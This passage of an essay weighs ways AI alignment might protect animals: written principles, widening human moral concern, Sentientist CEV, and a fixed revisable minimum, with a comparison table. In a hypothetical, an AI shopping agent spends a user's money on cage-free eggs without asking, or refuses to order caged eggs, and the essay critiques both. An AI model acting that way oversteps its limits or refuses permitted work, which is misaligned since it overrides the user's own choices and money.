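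Principles that never mention animals could also help them. Anima International gives the example of the principle that Anthropic's model Claude should have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", even if official bodies disagree. A model that followed this principle would have to report the evidence that hens feel pain, whatever a farming ministry said. But it could report that evidence accurately and still recommend the cheapest eggs.

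### The charge of imposing contested values

Most of a developer's customers eat meat, and few of them chose the people who write its principles. They could fairly ask what right a company has to build one side of a moral dispute into a product that hundreds of millions of people use. The objection would be just as serious if a company with religious owners had its model promote their faith.

A company can't avoid taking a side on animals. If it says nothing about them, the model will pick up the attitudes of its training text, and leaving those attitudes in place is also a choice. But this doesn't settle which side the company should take. It could still choose the option that most of its users would accept.

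A modest principle might pass that test, such as Anthis and Paez's claim that all sentient beings matter at least to some extent. People can accept this whether they care most about happiness, freedom or justice, and even if they think humans matter much more than animals. Far fewer people would agree that slaughter is wrong.

How the AI acts on the principle matters as much as its wording. Suppose the shopper asks an AI agent to order a dozen eggs. If it tells her that the cheapest ones come from caged hens and that cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more, it informs her and leaves the choice to her. If it spends the extra $1.37 without asking, it uses her money for a cause she may not share. If it refuses to order caged eggs at all, it makes the decision for her. The charge of imposing values is strong against the agent that refuses but weak against the one that only informs her. Unfortunately,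 informing her also does the least for the hens, since most shoppers who go by price will still buy the caged eggs.

A principle that respects users in this way gives little protection if users stop caring. It may also not last, since companies can rewrite their principles. Anima International expects ethical aims like this one to become harder to include as more interest groups pressure developers.

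### Widening human concern first

Developers would have less reason to drop such a principle if their customers wanted it. Anthis and Paez argue that people who want to do the most good should give priority to widening the moral circle, ideally until it includes all sentient beings. They don't expect a return to the worst treatment of women or children. They think concern is more likely to keep growing but stop short of beings very unlike us, such as sentient computer programs, which could exist in enormous numbers. If AI then fixes values in place, those beings will be left out.

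The strategy assumes that concern for one group makes people readier to care about the next. Anthis and Paez point out that William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade, also helped found Britain's first society for preventing cruelty to animals. People who believe in a sharp division between humans and animals also tend to be more prejudiced against other races. Anthis and Paez suggest that concern for farmed animals may lead to concern for digital minds.

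This evidence is suggestive at best. Reformers who took up both causes may already have been unusually compassionate, and the correlation with prejudice doesn't show that reducing one attitude would reduce the other. Nazi Germany had an animal protection law, so concern for animals can exist without concern for people. There is better evidence that a moral campaign can defeat a strong economic interest, since the British slave trade was highly profitable in the years before Parliament abolished it.

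Concern could also grow too wide. If 100 people who share 1,000 meals start sharing them equally with 900 beings who turn out to feel nothing, each person's share falls from ten meals to one. Anthis and Paez reply that people should weigh each view by how likely they think it is to be right, and that history contains far more cases of wrongful exclusion than of wrongful inclusion. That history looks less one-sided if it includes William of Wykeham's chaplains and the sacrifices to Pan. Still, people lost some wealth through those mistakes, while the victims of exclusion often lost their freedom or their lives.

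Browning and Veit think kinder attitudes could become an "attractor state", a condition that tends to last once a society reaches it. If so, one successful campaign would keep helping animals for centuries. Japan's taboo on meat is mixed evidence for this, since it lasted for centuries but collapsed when incentives changed.

Even if the campaign succeeds, wider human concern may be neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to treat animals well. It may be unnecessary because designers who care nothing for hens could build an AI that reasons its way to better values than theirs. It may be insufficient because designers who love animals could still make a technical mistake, lose a race to a less careful rival, or be wrong about some other moral question. The value of a campaign is roughly

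(rise in the chance that concern is wide) × (a − b),

where a is the chance that AI protects animals if human concern is wide, and b is the chance that it does so if concern is narrow. If a campaign makes wide concern 5 percentage points more likely, and a and b are 60% and 40%, it raises the chance of protection by one point. That would be worth a great deal if the future contains as many sentient beings as Anthis and Paez think it might. Technical work that raised b by two points would matter only if concern turned out to be narrow, so it would do more than the campaign whenever the chance of wide concern was below 50%.

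The gap between a and b depends on what the AI is aligned to. If it follows people's values, wide human concern is almost the only protection animals have. Under Sentientist CEV, that concern would hardly matter once the AI was running, though it might determine whether anyone agreed to build the AI. The strategy therefore makes most sense for people who expect AI to keep serving human preferences.

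Anthis and Paez cite Paul Christiano's objection that competing efforts to spread values may largely cancel out. If animal advocates and the meat industry each spend another million dollars on persuasion, attitudes may end up where they started. They also cite his point that values change on reflection, so people might later abandon what a campaign taught them, or might have reached the same view without it. The first objection is weaker for animals than for most causes, because few people see a small moral circle as worth defending, though many will defend their diet.

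Lack of time may be the greatest difficulty. Anima International thinks AI could be improving itself without human involvement within a few years, which would leave little time to change a whole society's attitudes. Campaigners could save time by persuading only the few people who write AI companies' principles. Anthis and Paez recommend reaching those who will make decisions about advanced AI, and want public and private institutions to put wider concern into their charters. But if only a few insiders support a principle, their successors can easily remove it.

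### A fixed minimum with the rest open

These plans can be combined. Designers could make a small amount of protection very hard to remove and let people revise everything else. Anima International looks for the "minimum viable values" that would reliably lead AI to a future that is good for animals. It suggests that AI should extend compassion and fairness to any being capable of suffering or autonomy, whatever it is made of. People who worry about digital minds and people who worry about hens could both support this, and it leaves the hardest questions for later.

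A minimum this broad might end up requiring nothing. If concern faded, people could keep the wording and decide that compassion allows cages. A precise rule, such as a ban on confining a bird so tightly that she can't spread her wings, would be harder to reinterpret but wouldn't protect fish. Designers could reduce both problems by fixing a broad principle along with some specific examples, and by making it easy for later generations to add beings and protections but hard to remove them.

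Suppose removing protection for animals required three majority votes, ten years apart. If each vote independently had a 30% chance of going against the animals, the chance of losing all three would be 2.7%. But public opinion changes slowly, so the votes would tend to go the same way and the chance would be higher, though never more than 30%. This rule would protect animals well during a recession or a passing fashion, but if people permanently stopped caring, it would only delay the loss by twenty years.

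To do more than that, the minimum would have to bind people who had permanently rejected it, and they might have a good reason, such as discovering that some animals it covers feel nothing. A sensible design would therefore let new evidence about sentience change which beings the minimum covers, but would not let people drop a being merely because they had stopped minding its pain. Someone would have to judge whether people had found new evidence or just stopped caring, and people who want to eat an animal are inclined to believe that it feels little.

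The table compares the plans by what they would probably do for animals, assuming that the technology works.

| Plan | If human concern grows | If it holds steady | If it shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow people's values | Treatment improves along with people's priorities | Animals get about what people now give them, perhaps with better planning | Protection fades too, and may end suddenly |
| CEV of humans, run soon | Later growth adds little, because the AI relies on what today's people would conclude | Animals do well only if reflection favours them | Later loss does little harm if today's people would have cared on reflection |
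| Sentientist CEV | Animals count in any case, so the gain over other plans is smaller | Large improvement on present conduct | Largest gain over other plans, but strong human opposition |
| Principles written in now | They may fall behind opinion and need updating | They help where people act worse than they say they should | They help until a company removes them |
| Widen human concern first | Improvement comes sooner | A campaign might restart growth | A campaign might slow the loss, but can't prevent it alone |
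| Fixed minimum, the rest revisable | Costs little, because people can add protections | Rules out the worst treatment | Keeps the minimum but loses most of what lies above it |

The fixed minimum is not the best plan for animals in any of the three columns, but it avoids the worst result in the last one and leaves people in control of nearly everything else. That makes it attractive to someone who doesn't know which future to expect. In one respect it is also the hardest plan to engineer, because the rule has to survive every later round of training. The compassion that Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained into a small model did not survive later training.
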